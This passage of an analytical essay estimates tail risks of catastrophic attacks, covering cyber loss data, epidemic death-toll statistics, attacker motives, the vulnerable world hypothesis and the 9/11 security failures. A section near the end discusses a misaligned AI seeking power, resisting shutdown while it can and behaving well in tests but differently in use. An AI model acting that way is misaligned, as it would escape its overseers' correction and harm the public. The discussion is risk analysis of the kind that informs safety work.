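| MyDoom | 2004 | $4–38.5 billion | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $3–57 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| MOVEit | 2023 | $1–15.8 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | $1–5.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

The high figures for Klez, SoBig and MyDoom depend largely on Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Johansmeyer treats this criticism as perhaps the best sign of the firm's credibility, an inference that is hard to follow. The three events make up just over half of the total. Using the lowest estimate for MyDoom would by itself reduce the total by $65 billion.

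Johansmeyer's earlier article, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, discusses four catastrophes that happened within 16 months and argues that such events have become more frequent but smaller. MOVEit was a mass theft of data through a file-transfer program. Attacks on Change Healthcare, which serves American health care, and CDK, which serves car dealers, followed in 2024. The fourth, CrowdStrike, was a system error, not an attack. The 2026 paper puts the combined losses from all four at $5.3 billion.

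The published estimates of losses from MOVEit, $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion, came from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165. Johansmeyer points out that this method implies a loss of about $198 million for one reinsurance company, nearly 80% of its yearly premiums, yet the company showed no sign of distress. Insurers told him that the total was below $1 billion. The falling cost per record also supports a lower total. At $1 to $5 each, the 60 to 96 million records implied by the published estimates would cost less than half a billion dollars.

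Some of the decline after 2004 could be an artifact, since Johansmeyer checked the recent estimates against what insurers knew but tended to accept high ones for the early worms. That can't explain the whole decline, because the early period remains far worse even with the lowest estimates for the four large early worms in the table and the highest for MOVEit and CrowdStrike. With those estimates, damage from 1998 to 2004 falls from $293 billion to about $178 billion, and damage from the four recent events rises to about $24 billion.

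### What 24 events can say about a once-a-century loss

Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes have been economically manageable and that societies could absorb larger ones. Natural disasters caused $320 billion of damage in 2024, almost as much as all 24 cyber catastrophes in 27 years combined. The conclusion about past events is convincing even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of two.

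The past 27 years are a short sample, though. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is a 76% chance that 27 years will pass without one. The absence of an event larger than SoBig since 1998 is not enough to reject even a 10% yearly chance of one at the usual 95% level.

Fitting a power law to the 24 events, starting at $800 million, gives a tail exponent of about 0.5 by the standard formula, with a standard error of 0.1. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this small sample by adding "cyber kittens", events that cost less than $1 billion. They used a language model to find these events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and estimated the losses from the number of victims. The small events were consistent with Johansmeyer's large ones, and a power law was plausible. Events became five to seven times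 rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.70 to 0.85.

The exponent determines the once-a-century loss, meaning the size that one event per century exceeds on average. At 24 events in 27 years, a century would bring about 89, so the once-a-century loss is the size that 1 event in 89 exceeds:

$$0.8 \times 89^{1/a} \text{ billion dollars}$$

| Assumption | Tail exponent | Once-a-century loss |
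|---|---|---|
| All 24 events, with the exponent fitted to them | 0.5 | $6 trillion |
| All 24 events, with the exponents from Henderson and colleagues | 0.70–0.85 | $160–490 billion |
| Only the seven events since 2009 | 1.0 | $31 billion |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest, and this leaves out the uncertainty within each row. In the first row, an exponent one standard error higher gives $1.4 trillion, and one standard error lower gives an implausible $60 trillion. In the last row, the same changes give a range of $11 billion to about $270 billion. Twenty-four events are too few to determine whether a once-a-century attack would cause a bad year for insurers or a worldwide depression.

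Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times as large as the largest of 2020–2024 about once every 206 years, at a cost of $100 billion to $250 billion. They consider this "catastrophic, but not extraordinary" compared with other risks that insurers cover. Small events largely determine their curve, as in the terrorism forecasts that Mohler criticized. The curve also fits poorly with the early worms. It implies a $73 billion event roughly once a century, but Johansmeyer lists two, SoBig and MyDoom, in consecutive years. Either the estimates for those worms are far too high or the internet of 2003 was more dangerous than today's.

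Johansmeyer favors the second explanation and credits the growing maturity of computer security. There is some statistical support for this. At the average rate for the whole period, about 14 events would be expected in the 16 years since 2009, and the chance of seven or fewer was only about 3%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because starting the count in 2009 favors his explanation. If the improvement is permanent, the last row of the table is the best guide, and optimists are right about the tail as well as the average. But AI is changing both attackers and defenders, and every row rests on the assumption that they will go on much as they have.

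Even the $6 trillion loss in the first row is less than a tenth of the world's yearly consumption, so it would be terrible but not ruinous. This comparison covers only harm that can be measured in money. An attack that cut off electricity or water for months could kill far more people than any event on Johansmeyer's list did, and a tail fitted to the cost of cleaning up after email worms is almost no help in estimating how likely that is.

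## The record of epidemics

Disease has killed on a scale that no terrorist attack or cyberattack has approached. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the Black Death of the 14th century killed 137.5 million people, about a third of everyone alive, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed 58.5 million. The 72 epidemics in the data have a median of 76,000 deaths and a mean of 4.9 million. Their tail exponent is about 0.6, compared with about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, which means that an event ten times as large is about four times as rare for epidemics and about 25 times as rare for terrorist attacks.

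### How the cap on deaths shapes the average

With an exponent this low, the mean is finite only because world population caps the death toll. To account for the cap, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale until it lies at infinity. Each death toll $y$ becomes

$$z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

where $H$ is the world population of 7.7 billion and $L$ is the smallest toll in the data. For epidemics on the list, the change is tiny, and the Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. A toll of half of humanity would become 5.3 billion, 99% would become 35 billion, and everyone would become infinity.

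They then fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched tolls of the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, convert the curve back into real deaths and take its average. The result is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million for the plain average of the same epidemics. The curve's average is higher because it allows for epidemics larger than any on record.

The mean of 20.1 million deaths seems to be a mistake. It is supposed to describe epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, but the paper's formula gives 20.1 million only with the scale parameter derived for all epidemics. With the scale parameter fitted to epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the formula gives about 57 million.

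Even without the slip, the figure would depend on how the curve approaches the cap. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) kept the exponent at 0.62, tried other ways of limiting the death toll, and got means between 2.7 million and 29.9 million. Cutting the power law off sharply at the world population gave 18.3 million. Cirillo and Taleb's method gives a higher mean because it takes all the probability that the power law assigns to impossible tolls and moves it to just below the cap. In a simplified version that Corral analyzes, about 1 in 700 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kills everyone on Earth, and those extinctions contribute 11 million of the 29.9 million mean.

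Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless, which seems right, and that planners should use other measures of risk. But the historical data also can't show whether the 1 in 700 figure is realistic, which matters to anyone worried about ruin.

### Power law or log-normal?

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) also disputes the power law itself. A log-normal curve fits all 72 epidemics, while the paper's power law, with an exponent of 0.34, fits only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. The table shows how many epidemics of each size the curves predict in a list of 72.

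| Deaths | Corral's power law | Cirillo and Taleb's capped curve | Corral's log-normal | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million or more | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 100 million or more | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 billion or more | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Corral's power law gives each epidemic on the list a 3.8% chance of killing at least 100 million people, and the log-normal gives it a 1.6% chance. Only one of the 72 epidemics, the Black Death, was that large. The chance of seeing exactly one is 18% under the power law and 37% under the log-normal, so the evidence favors the log-normal by only two to one. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence from this count alone would take a list of roughly 300 epidemics.

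Cirillo and Taleb's curve is much closer to the log-normal than the dispute suggests. The two are nearly identical up to 100 million deaths and differ by a factor of about 1.5 at a billion. Cirillo and Taleb's curve gives only a 24% chance that a list of 72 epidemics would include even one with a billion deaths, so the record provides little evidence about epidemics that large.

Statistical tests don't settle whether the tail of epidemic deaths follows a power law or a log-normal distribution. Corral found that the log-normal did not fit significantly better than the power law for the 21 largest epidemics, but did once smaller epidemics were included. Either a power-law tail or a log-normal could produce this result. When Corral simulated samples from a log-normal, the test did not reject the power law for the largest 23 events, on average. The fitted power-law exponent also rises as the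 minimum death toll is raised, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 among the very largest epidemics, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

A log-normal distribution offers little reassurance about large epidemics. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, Corral's log-normal gives an expected final toll of 109 million, five times the average for actual epidemics that reached a million deaths.

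A very simple model gives theoretical support for the power law. It depends on $R$, the average number of people each infected person infects. If $R$ is below 1, outbreaks stay small. If it is above 1, an outbreak that starts with one person either dies out by luck or grows until it runs out of people to infect. Outbreaks come in all sizes only when $R$ is exactly 1, and the tail exponent is then 0.5. Corral suggests that large epidemics may end up near this point because societies act when deaths mount, which pushes $R$ down toward 1. An exponent of 0.5 is not far from the estimates, though the model's exponent would be higher if a few people infected many others.

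The list also has large gaps. It contains only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. Corral names ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that are missing from it. Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by changing every death toll by up to 20% and by dropping up to seven epidemics at random, and the estimated exponent stayed below 1. As Corral points out, dropping epidemics at random can't correct for a record in which most of the missing epidemics are small. These gaps make the typical epidemic look too deadly and huge epidemics look too common relative to small ones. The fit above 200,000 deaths is probably less affected, because historians are less likely to have overlooked epidemics of that size.

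Mixing plague, cholera and influenza from different centuries could also distort the curve. Mixing probably doesn't fully explain the heavy tail, since Campolieti (2021) found a heavy tail for influenza alone in American data from 1900 to 2018.

### How often extreme epidemics happen

Planners need to know the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic, which depends on how many epidemics start and how large they get. Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They found that epidemic intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population) has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71. They assumed that this distribution has stayed the same, while the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold.

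They estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918, measured over 20-year periods, has ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% since 1600. It was about 1.1% when that pandemic struck and is about 0.25% now, or once in 400 years. The 95% interval of 332 to 489 years accounts for errors in the historical figures but not for uncertainty about the curve. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades, such an epidemic would be expected once in 127 years. At the present rate, they estimate that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 would occur once in 59 years.

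In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur more than once in 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment became available within a year. They extended the curve to nearly 90 times the intensity of the worst epidemic in their data, so the estimate depends more on the power law than on evidence about disease.

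Simulation can help make up for the short historical record. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter in a 2025 World Bank volume. Millions of outbreaks spread through a model of the world's population, travel and medical care. In the simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year. Half of the outbreaks killed about 120 people each, while the 1.4% that killed more than 50 million accounted for 68% of all deaths. The chance of a pandemic with more than 100 million deaths was 0.6% a year.

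A three-year pandemic as intense as that of 1918 would kill about 130 million people today. The simulations give a pandemic of that size a yearly chance of about 0.4%, less than twice the historical estimate from Marani and colleagues. Beyond that size, the simulated and historical tails differ considerably. In the simulations, the once-in-1,000-years pandemic kills 220 million people, about three times as many as the once-in-a-century one. With a tail exponent of 0.62 and no cap, the ratio would be about 40. Madhav and colleagues warn that their model may fail at this extreme, because societies might respond far more strongly than it assumes, or collapse.

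*When models and reality clash* (2024), by the REPPARE research group at the University of Leeds, reviewed an earlier version of the chapter and called its estimates inflated. It objected that an average of 2.5 million deaths a year is well above the 1.3 million from tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infection. That comparison is weak evidence, because a few enormous pandemics produce most of the average and the toll in nearly every year is far below it. A better objection is that the model relies heavily on data from before antibiotics. The simulations include modern medicine, but nobody has seen how well it would work against a disease as severe as the 1918 influenza.

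### From natural outbreaks to deliberate attacks

These studies treat epidemics as natural events, though their origin isn't always certain. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* attributes the 1977 influenza epidemic to Soviet vaccine trials or a laboratory accident, and *Converging and emerging threats to health security* notes that health agencies assume epidemics are natural and don't routinely test for anything else. Still, the record contains no known deliberate pandemic. Madhav and colleagues didn't model deliberate release because that would require knowing what terrorists can do and how they plan.

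Attacks would differ from natural outbreaks in several ways, most of which make the tail heavier. The most important difference is that attackers could design the disease. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and also kill or sterilize nearly everyone it reached. An attacker might deliberately try to combine these properties. The attempt could fail, and many engineered diseases might spread less well than natural ones. Design could therefore cause the typical attack to fail while making the worst attack deadlier than any recorded epidemic.

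Attackers can also start an outbreak in several places. *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* (2025) ran thousands of simulated outbreaks from identical starting conditions, and some ended almost at once while others grew large. A natural disease that enters the human population once may therefore die out by chance. If one introduction has a 10% chance of growing into a large outbreak, ten independent introductions have a 65% chance of producing at least one. Multiple introductions make large outbreaks more frequent, and could also make them larger if health services can't contain them all at once. Air travel has narrowed this difference between attacks and natural outbreaks. In 2003, one person with SARS infected ten others at a hotel in Hong Kong. Six of them took international flights, which led to outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days.

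A third difference is that an attacker, unlike an evolving virus, can study preparedness plans and wait until hospitals are full. An attacker could also release a disease again just as restrictions ended, which would undo the feedback that holds $R$ near 1 in Corral's theory. This too makes the tail heavier. Fear that the disease would spread back to their own side may deter many attackers and so reduce the number of attacks, but it doesn't deter people who don't care about that risk.

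Modern medicine works in the opposite direction. Marani and colleagues deliberately left out epidemics after 1945 and those that vaccines or treatments had ended, so their curve describes disease without those defenses. For a disease that doctors can treat, the curve should overstate today's tail, perhaps by a lot. It should overstate the tail less for a new disease, natural or engineered, until a treatment exists. Population growth and travel also offset some of the benefit of medicine. The Antonine plague killed 7.5 million people, and the same share of humanity today would be more than 280 million.

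Nobody can add these effects together, because no data show how large any of them is. Even a correct tail exponent would give only the relative frequency of large and small attacks. Estimating the yearly risk also requires the number of attempts, which may change as biotechnology and AI make such attacks easier. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* states that there is no historical record of biological attacks on a global scale, and partly uses an informal survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks.

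The survey's median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports estimates of 5% for a natural pandemic that kills more than a billion people and 10% for an engineered one. The participants thus considered an engineered pandemic twice as likely as a natural one to kill more than a billion people, but 40 times as likely to kill everyone. They evidently expected engineered disease to have a much heavier tail, but these were informal guesses, and the record of past epidemics can't confirm or refute them.

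## Attackers who want money and attackers who want destruction

Attackers often choose to do much less damage than they could. A criminal gang that can shut down one hospital chain may gain nothing from shutting down every hospital in the country, while a cult that hopes for the end of the world might gladly shut them all down. The tail of future attacks therefore depends on what attackers want as well as what their weapons can do.

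### A simple model of the choice

Suppose an attacker can choose how much damage $D$ to do, up to the limit of its ability. An extortionist expects a payment $R(D)$ and a punishment $P(D)$, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost. The profit is

$$R(D) - P(D)$$

Attackers who threaten more damage collect more money, but with diminishing returns, because no victim can pay more than it has. Punishment keeps growing with the damage, because larger attacks attract more police. Suppose that threatening damage $D$ brings a payment of $2\sqrt{D}$ and an expected punishment of $0.1D$, both in millions of dollars.

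| Damage | Payment | Expected punishment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 900 | 60 | 90 | −30 |

The extortionist profits most from causing $100 million of damage, and would stop there even if able to cause $10 billion. An attacker who wants destruction gains more as the damage grows, and so is limited only by ability. If AI makes both attackers ten times as capable, the extortionist still aims for $100 million of damage, while the other attacker aims for ten times as much as before.

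The extortionist's preferred level of damage can change, though. Doubling the payment for any given amount of damage raises it from $100 million to $400 million, and doubling the expected punishment lowers it to $25 million. The cost of preparing an attack affects only whether the extortionist attacks. If each attack costs $12 million to prepare, none is worth making. If AI cuts that cost to $5 million, attacks begin, and each still does $100 million in damage. Cheaper tools would then bring more attacks of the same size, much like the pattern Eling and colleagues found in two decades of cyber losses.

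Thieves have less reason than extortionists to limit the size of their attacks, since they gain every extra dollar they steal. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. *The State of Ransomware* (Harpur, 2026), a security company's monthly survey, carries a headline that puts the assets affected by a 2026 attack on another exchange, Binance, at $6.3 billion, though "affected" may not mean stolen.

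### How much restraint ransomware groups show

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Doing its Job* (Insurance Journal, 2026) summarizes a study by the insurance broker Willis of 5,500 cyber claims from 95 countries. The average demand is $3.8 million and the average payment is $1.5 million, so attackers settle for about 40% of what they ask. The average loss is $5.3 million, and the largest single loss exceeds $500 million. These figures fit attackers who set prices that victims can pay, but the damage far exceeds the attackers' income.

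Victims pay extortionists because they fear damage, so extortionists have a reason to exaggerate it. In April 2026, attackers who broke into Canvas, an education platform, claimed to have data on 275 million people. Public filings had confirmed about 18,400, according to *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026).

Some groups have reacted to unwanted attention much as the model predicts. In May 2021 an attack by the group DarkSide shut down Colonial Pipeline and led to a fuel shortage in the eastern United States. DarkSide announced that its goal was to make money, not to cause problems for society, and promised to vet its partners' targets. Within days it said it was closing, and American authorities later recovered about half of the $4.4 million ransom. At the end of 2022 another group, LockBit, apologized for an attack on a children's hospital in Toronto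 and offered the hospital a free tool to unlock its files.

Police pressure can also backfire. After the FBI disrupted the group BlackCat in December 2023, its administrator encouraged its partners to attack hospitals, according to an advisory from American agencies. Two months later, the group attacked Change Healthcare. The company's owner paid $22 million, and Johansmeyer puts the damage at $1.6 billion, about 70 times as much. In the model, a group that already expects severe punishment has little more to lose from a larger attack, so its ceiling rises.

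### Extreme harm without the intention

The model's ceiling applies to the damage attackers intend, but the actual damage can be much larger. DarkSide probably didn't want a fuel shortage, which brought it a lot of trouble and no extra money. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover harmed more than 5,000 other organizations and cost about £1.9 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The article links the attack to a loose collective of hackers called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Even a $25 million ransom would have been about 1% of the damage.

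Results differ most from intentions when programs spread by themselves. The creator of the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 later said he had wanted to steal passwords to use the internet for free, but the worm became the fourth-costliest event on Johansmeyer's list. Greed therefore limits the tail only when attackers can control how far their attacks spread. Many can, because they break into one network at a time, but a gang that used AI to write a worm might lose that control.

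### States, and two estimates of what they have done

Governments sometimes gain from damaging an enemy, but a large attack invites retaliation and may spread to their own territory. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* argues that potential attackers, unsure whether the United States could identify them, won't risk massive retaliation for a catastrophic attack, though they readily take the same risk for espionage and coercion. Johansmeyer writes in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* that fear of spillover and self-harm has also led to considerable restraint.

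Two estimates of the damage from state cyberattacks look hard to reconcile. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined the largest cyber losses over five years and found that state-affiliated actors were behind one in five. Johansmeyer's headline estimate of the damage from states is $40 billion over 26 years.

| | Cyentia Institute | Johansmeyer |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015–2019 | 1998–2024 |
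| Events | 103 very large losses, with a median of $47 million | 24 events that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million |
| Total losses | $18 billion | $356 billion |
| Losses from state actors | $7.8 billion (43%) | $40 billion (11%) |

Johansmeyer doesn't say which events make up the $40 billion, but three on his list add up to almost exactly that. They are Yaha, a worm that came out of a conflict between India and Pakistan ($21.7 billion), the Russian attack NotPetya ($13 billion), and WannaCry, which the US government blames on North Korea ($5.2 billion). The Yaha figure comes from a single estimate, and it isn't clear that a government directed the worm. Without Yaha, the states' share falls to 5%.

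Most of the difference comes from the periods the studies cover. Email worms from before 2005 dominate Johansmeyer's total, and few of them had any known link to a government. Between 2015 and 2019 his list contains only NotPetya and WannaCry, so the states' share for those years is 100%, higher than Cyentia's 43%. The rest of the difference arises because Cyentia includes disasters at single companies, many of them caused by criminals, while Johansmeyer leaves these out. Johansmeyer (2026) explains in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* that a large loss at one victim doesn't necessarily have the same wide effects, and gives Jaguar Land Rover as an example. That is a strange example, because the attack harmed 5,000 other organizations. At roughly $2.5 billion, it would have been the largest event on his list since 2017.

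In Cyentia's data, the average state-backed event cost about three times as much as the average of other events. Cyentia's later *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* looked at incidents that affected several organizations. It attributed 44% of the losses to ransomware and more than $10 billion to state-affiliated actors. These figures can overlap because states sometimes use ransomware.

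The evidence roughly matches the model, with states typically doing more damage than criminals but far less than a catastrophe. No state has carried out a catastrophic cyberattack, but the evidence can't show how far this is due to restraint rather than inability. If the threat of retaliation restrains states, a technology that hid the attacker's identity or disabled the victim's ability to strike back could quickly remove that restraint.

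### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented group that wanted mass destruction is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse and later that they should hasten it. The change seems to have followed the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) draws on interviews with cult members from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011).

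Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, about two dozen properties, and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had studied for a doctorate in virology. Yet its repeated biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed no one. The cult also made chemical weapons and came to rely on them. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

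Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that biological weapons may be much harder for terrorists to make than many people claim. Asahara, Aum's leader, reached a similar conclusion, and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. But Bleek blames Aum's failure on bungling as much as on the difficulty of the task, and thinks that later groups might be more competent. Aum also kept trying after each failure, and the authorities didn't notice its biological attacks until after its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

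Very few groups have made such attempts. When Rosenau wrote, Aum was the only one known to have tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Bleek counts two known non-state attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. Two cases in roughly 40 years are compatible with a true rate from one every 5 or 6 years to one every 165 years. The count is also weak evidence about motive, because people who would like to cause a plague but know they can't may never try.

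### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. In his main thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would use it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. They would destroy one city after another, even though almost everyone else would be horrified.

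Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation, he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of its economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

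The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this group, which would be over 8,000 people today. Threats of punishment don't deter them, even if they are certain to be caught. A more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people could build a nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that kills billions, one success would be enough to bring down civilization, and Bostrom expects that this would probably happen within a few years.

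Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the required number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. That interval covers 0.3 of the six tenfold ranges, so the chance of disaster falls by 5 percentage points. With three ranges instead of six, it falls by 10.

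Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that the residual isn't a fixed group, that little is known about who belongs to it, and that less totalitarianism would shrink it. His main illustration is a character in a science fiction novel, which is thin evidence. He argues more convincingly that Bostrom's preferred remedy, policing that could catch anyone who begins to prepare an attack, might radicalize more people and so enlarge the residual.

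### Ability and motive

One reason for the lack of catastrophic attacks may be that the people who could carry them out don't want to. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and therefore a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs through the mail and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

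Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei. He answers that if attacks are hard, those who succeed will be capable people, even if most people who want to kill are not. This reasoning is statistically sound, but it also means data on successful attackers can't confirm the correlation.

An example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose 10,000 people can make a catastrophic weapon today, AI raises that number to 100 million, and one person in a million in the general population wants to use one.

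| Situation | People able | Share of them who would attack | Expected attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with ability and motive unrelated | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| Today, with experts 100 times less willing than others | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
| With AI | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| With AI, if only one in 1,000 of the willing acts | 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

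AI makes 10,000 times as many people able to attack. If the newly able people are on average 100 times as willing to attack as experts are, the expected number of attackers rises a millionfold. A long record without attacks would then be a poor basis for predicting future attacks.

The bottom row represents the objection that people who could attack may not bother. Amodei considers this the best objection and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of patient work, even with an AI system's help. In the example, this reluctance reduces the expected number of attackers from 100 to 0.1 and the chance of at least one to about 10%.

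Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives change for no obvious reason, and he notes that methods of murder seem to spread like fads. Serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the shift. The September 11 hijackers showed that ideological terrorists can be patient. Still, Amodei would bet that biological attacks won't begin the moment they become widely possible. He expects the danger to build up over several years, across millions of people.

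The case of Aum supports part of each side's argument. Its members had the patience that loners may lack, but not the expertise that AI might supply. This suggests that small, committed groups are at least as worrying as disturbed individuals. Police are better at stopping groups than lone attackers, but AI could reduce that advantage by letting one person do the work of a team.

The expected number of attackers also determines whether reducing the residual is worthwhile. If 100 attackers are expected and the weapon needs only one, halving their number achieves almost nothing, as Bostrom argues. If the expected number is 0.1, halving it cuts the chance of an attack from about 10% to 5%. Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives therefore applies when attackers are plentiful, and nobody has good evidence that AI will make them so.

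### Where a misaligned AI system would fit

A misaligned AI system could resemble either kind of attacker. Amodei describes the common argument that training on many tasks may teach a system to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Such a system, like an extortionist, would use damage as a means to an end, and the risk of being shut down might restrain it. But its preferred level of damage could be enormous if people stood in its way, and that risk would restrain it only while people could still shut it down.

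Amodei finds this argument too tidy and worries more broadly about strange results of training. A system might decide that humanity deserves to be exterminated because people eat animals, or that it is playing a video game it can win only by defeating everyone else. It would then seek destruction for its own sake, and only its abilities would limit the damage.

The negative correlation between ability and destructive motive in people does not protect against AI systems. It depends on careers and reputations, whereas an AI system gets both its abilities and its motives from training. Amodei expects developers to run millions of copies of a powerful model, and a flaw in training could give every copy the same destructive motive. This would be an especially dangerous common-mode failure, since a violent person is usually surrounded by people who don't share the motive. However, developers can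 examine and retrain a model before releasing it, which nobody can do with the human population. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but not an inevitable one, and warns that a model may behave well in tests but differently in use.

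## Case histories: rare attacks that got through strong defenses

Defenders prepare for the attackers they know, so an attacker with an unfamiliar goal or an unexpected way in may meet little resistance. Case histories show how this happens, which loss databases rarely do. Five well-documented cases are the attacks of September 11, the anthrax letters of 2001, the NotPetya attack of 2017, the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, and a backdoor in the software XZ Utils, which an engineer found in 2024 before it did any known damage.

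### September 11

By 2001, no terrorist had hijacked an American airliner for 15 years, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set the security rules, relied on layers of defense. It worried mostly about bombs, which had killed many more airline passengers than hijackers had.

The FAA's plan for hijackings, the Common Strategy, was based on scores of cases since the 1960s. Crews learned to give hijackers what they wanted, land safely and let the police or the military take over. The longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. This was good advice for the typical hijacker, who wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. The September 11 hijackers wanted to use the aircraft as weapons, so a cooperative crew made their task easier.

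The commission's staff described in *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* how the hijackers got past four layers:

- **Intelligence:** The FAA had no specific and credible report of the plot. It had considered the possibility of suicide hijackings since at least 1998, but told airlines in 2000 and early 2001 that no group seemed to be thinking of them.
- **Prescreening:** The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department list had about 60,000, including two of the hijackers. A computer program flagged seven of the 19 hijackers as possible risks, and two more attracted scrutiny because their identification was inadequate. Four of these nine had no checked bags, so nothing happened to them. Airline staff scanned the bags of three others for explosives, and held the bags of the last two until the men had boarded.
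- **Checkpoints:** All 19 hijackers passed. The rules allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a screener who found one would have handed it back.
- **Security on board:** The country had 33 air marshals, who didn't guard domestic flights. Crews had no guidance on what to do if hijackers became violent.

Cooperating with hijackers and holding a bag until its owner boards both make sense if attackers want to live. Several layers of defense therefore relied on the same assumption and failed together, a common-mode failure in planning rather than equipment. Stronger cockpit doors alone might not have helped. Early in 2001, a pilots' representative said he would open even a vault-like door if hijackers were threatening to strangle a flight attendant.

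Whether this was a strong defense is debatable. Government testers had repeatedly found that screeners missed even obvious test items, yet many officials took the years without a hijacking as proof that screening worked. Those years could also mean that few people tried. If two groups had tried in a decade and the defense had a 50% chance of stopping each, there would still have been a 25% chance of no hijackings. The wider record of terrorism gave a better warning than the record of hijackings. Clauset and Woodard used it to estimate an 11–35% chance of an attack this large over four decades.

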